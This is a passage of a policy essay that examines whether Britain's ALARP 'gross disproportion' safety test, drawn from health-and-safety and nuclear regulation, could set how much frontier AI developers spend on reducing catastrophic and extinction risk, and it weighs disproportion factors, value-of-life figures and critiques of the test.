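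People who never agreed to a risk may deserve more protection than those who took it on. The British factors don't follow this principle consistently. The factor is up to 3 for workers, who are paid and know something about the job, but only about 2 for members of the public at low risk.

Whether consent justifies a disproportion factor depends partly on how the value of a life was estimated. The British figure rests on surveys of willingness to pay. If people would demand twice as much to accept a risk as they would pay to avoid it, a factor of 2 corrects the figure for a risk that a developer imposes. American values come mostly from wages, which already measure willingness to accept, so applying the factor to them would correct for the same difference twice. An American value of $10 million is about £7.5 million, nearly four times the British figure, so using it raises the limit on spending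 by more than applying a factor of 3 to the British figure would.

Some British researchers argue that the official monetary value of a life should be about ten times higher. If they are right, a disproportion factor of 10 would only correct that value. Road deaths would need the same correction, so this is no reason to treat AI more strictly than cars.

A developer also profits from a danger that mostly threatens other people, so left to itself it will spend too little on safety. Requiring the developer to count everyone's lives at full value already corrects for that with a disproportion factor of 1.

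### Losses left out of the count

In HSE's explosion example, deaths make up only 72% of the £9,283 and injuries make up the rest. HSE adds the injuries to the benefit before applying any factor. It makes sense to treat whatever else an extinction would destroy the same way. If people would pay as much for humanity to continue as for their own survival, the benefit doubles. Readers who doubt that claim can challenge it when it has its own line in the calculation, which is much harder to do when it is included in a general factor of 10.

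Future generations are the largest omission. On Jones's assumptions, one future generation is as numerous as the living and each member has twice as many years ahead, so the value of survival is

1 + (1 × 2) = 3

times the value to people now alive. In pounds, lowering the risk by one in a million would be worth about £50 billion worldwide instead of £17 billion. (In Jones's ten-year model the multiple is 3.7, because living people use up some of their remaining years before the danger arrives, and future people don't.)

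On the same assumptions, *n* future generations give a factor of 1 + 2*n*. A factor of 10 requires between four and five generations, a factor of 100 about 50, and a factor of 1,000 about 500. Anyone who defends a factor in the hundreds is therefore probably relying on the distant future, and should say so. That may be a good argument, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the interests of living people are enough.

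Jones counts the value of lives that extinction would prevent from ever starting, but British nuclear guidance does not. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, whose current version was published in October 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects companies to protect future generations as effectively as the present one. This applies to projects that last for decades and affect different populations over that time. Someone who falls ill in 2150 because of a badly built waste store is a victim in the ordinary sense, unlike someone who is never born.

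The smaller reasons can combine to give a larger factor. Multiplying a factor of 3 for a developer's self-serving estimates by 2 for mass death and 2 for imposed risk gives 12, slightly above HSE's usual maximum. Each of these factors is disputable, and using an independent estimate or an American value of a life would remove one of them. A factor of 3 to 10 is therefore arguable for frontier AI, but a very large one is not if only living people count.

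### Proposals to use the test for AI

The wording of the 1974 Act already covers a British AI laboratory, because the Act applies to every employer in Great Britain and protects outsiders as well as staff. But the duty extends only to reasonably foreseeable risks that the employer can control or mitigate. A court might well accept that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but find extinction too speculative to be reasonably foreseeable. Most of the leading developers also do much of their work outside Britain.

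Several recent papers suggest borrowing the test's reasoning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists ALARP among the established ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. It reports that AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which require particular safeguards once a model can do particular things. Many also use marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, but their baselines differ.

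Judging models by marginal risk lets each developer justify its own release by pointing to others. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a second one adds little danger, and a third developer can then cite the second to make the same argument. The reasoning is sound about benefit, because a safeguard removes little risk if a rival's model would cause the same disaster anyway. But it tends to make the industry's existing practice the standard, and HSE tells its inspectors that even a universal practice may fall short of what the law requires. Under ALARP, a developer has to say what more it could do and why doing it would be grossly disproportionate.

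A developer can't tell whether the calculation supports a very large disproportion factor without stating how bad the outcome would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance. In the framework, the developer promises to avoid "severe harm" without defining it, and gives no criteria for accepting risks from misaligned AI. Under the paper's criteria, a developer should state a maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally as a probability together with a number of deaths or a sum of money. With those numbers, an outsider could at least check the calculation.

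*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP to avoid ruling out the release of any model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The problem arises because safety engineers multiply the probability of an accident by its severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. ALARP is supposed to help because it lets a developer go ahead once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

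The disproportion test doesn't work if the severity is infinite, because any reduction in the risk would then have an infinite benefit and no cost could be disproportionate to it. Counting only the lives of people now alive gives a finite loss. At £2 million a life, extinction would be a loss of £16.6 quadrillion, so removing a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth £16.6 million, which a developer can compare with the price of a safeguard.

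*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the test to a more manageable problem, the use of neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical engineering. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs and weighs that harm against the benefits of using the model. According to the paper, too much pessimism blocks useful technology and too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely. Engineers can often estimate the risk of such failures from tests and past accidents, but the risk of extinction is much harder to estimate this way.

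### The case against

British judges and ministers have become uneasy about gross disproportion. The 2011 judgment in *Baker v Quantum*, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that says only "reasonably practicable". An independent taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton took up the criticism in its report on nuclear regulation and recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate to the risk.

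The evidence in the UK government taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* is a warning for anyone who wants to extend the test to AI. The review says that companies and regulators have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". One regulatory benchmark for public exposure to radiation from a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 from all sources. When Hitachi-GE proposed a proven reactor design, some inspectors objected to the position of its fuel pool. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp and would in effect have meant redesigning the whole site. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

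One problem is that the test ignores costs to outsiders. When a reactor is delayed, the replacement electricity may come from burning gas, which also damages people's health, but nuclear regulators can't consider that harm in individual decisions. HSE likewise tells inspectors to count only the costs that fall on the company. Applied to a pause in AI development, the rule would count the developer's lost revenue but not the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment, although the earlier calculations suggested those deaths could be a hundred times more important. A disproportion factor of 10 would then multiply the value of the lives saved by the pause without counting the lives lost.

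Critics of nuclear safety spending mainly object to spending money on risks that are already tiny and fairly well understood. AI risk doesn't fit that description on Ord's estimate or those of many other researchers, though it might if the true yearly risk were below one in a million.

ALARP also works best where people already know what a careful company does. HSE mostly judges a company's precautions by comparing them with established good practice, and uses cost-benefit analysis only in support. ONR says that good practice is less helpful in novel situations, where it is usually just a starting point. Frontier AI has little settled practice, so a regulator would have to rely on the calculation far more than British regulators normally do.

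The burden of proof makes this worse. A company that refuses a measure must show that its cost is grossly disproportionate. Take a £10 million safeguard, a factor of 10 and everyone's lives. The developer may refuse only if the safeguard lowers the risk of extinction by less than

£10 million ÷ (10 × £16.6 quadrillion) = 6 in 100 billion

and no test could establish that. Dropping the factor to 1 raises the threshold to 6 in 10 billion, which is just as far beyond proof. A strict reading would therefore make almost any cheap precaution compulsory, including useless ones, as long as someone could describe how it might help. The way out is probably to require some positive evidence that a safeguard works before the developer has to argue about its cost. HSE does something similar when it limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

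Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 10% may find even a factor of 10 too weak. For such cases, British regulators treat any risk above a certain level as unacceptable, and no cost-benefit analysis can justify it, even if the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. ONR expects urgent action when a nuclear site exceeds that level and may shut it down. Such a limit depends on the size of the remaining risk, so unlike any disproportion factor, it could stop a dangerous project even when no affordable safeguard would help.

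The meaning of gross disproportion may soon change for nuclear companies. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, ministers promised to define the term in legislation without reducing protection for workers or the public. They planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. The new definition is meant for the nuclear industry, but anyone proposing a disproportion factor for AI would have to explain why AI developers should face a stricter test than nuclear reactor operators.
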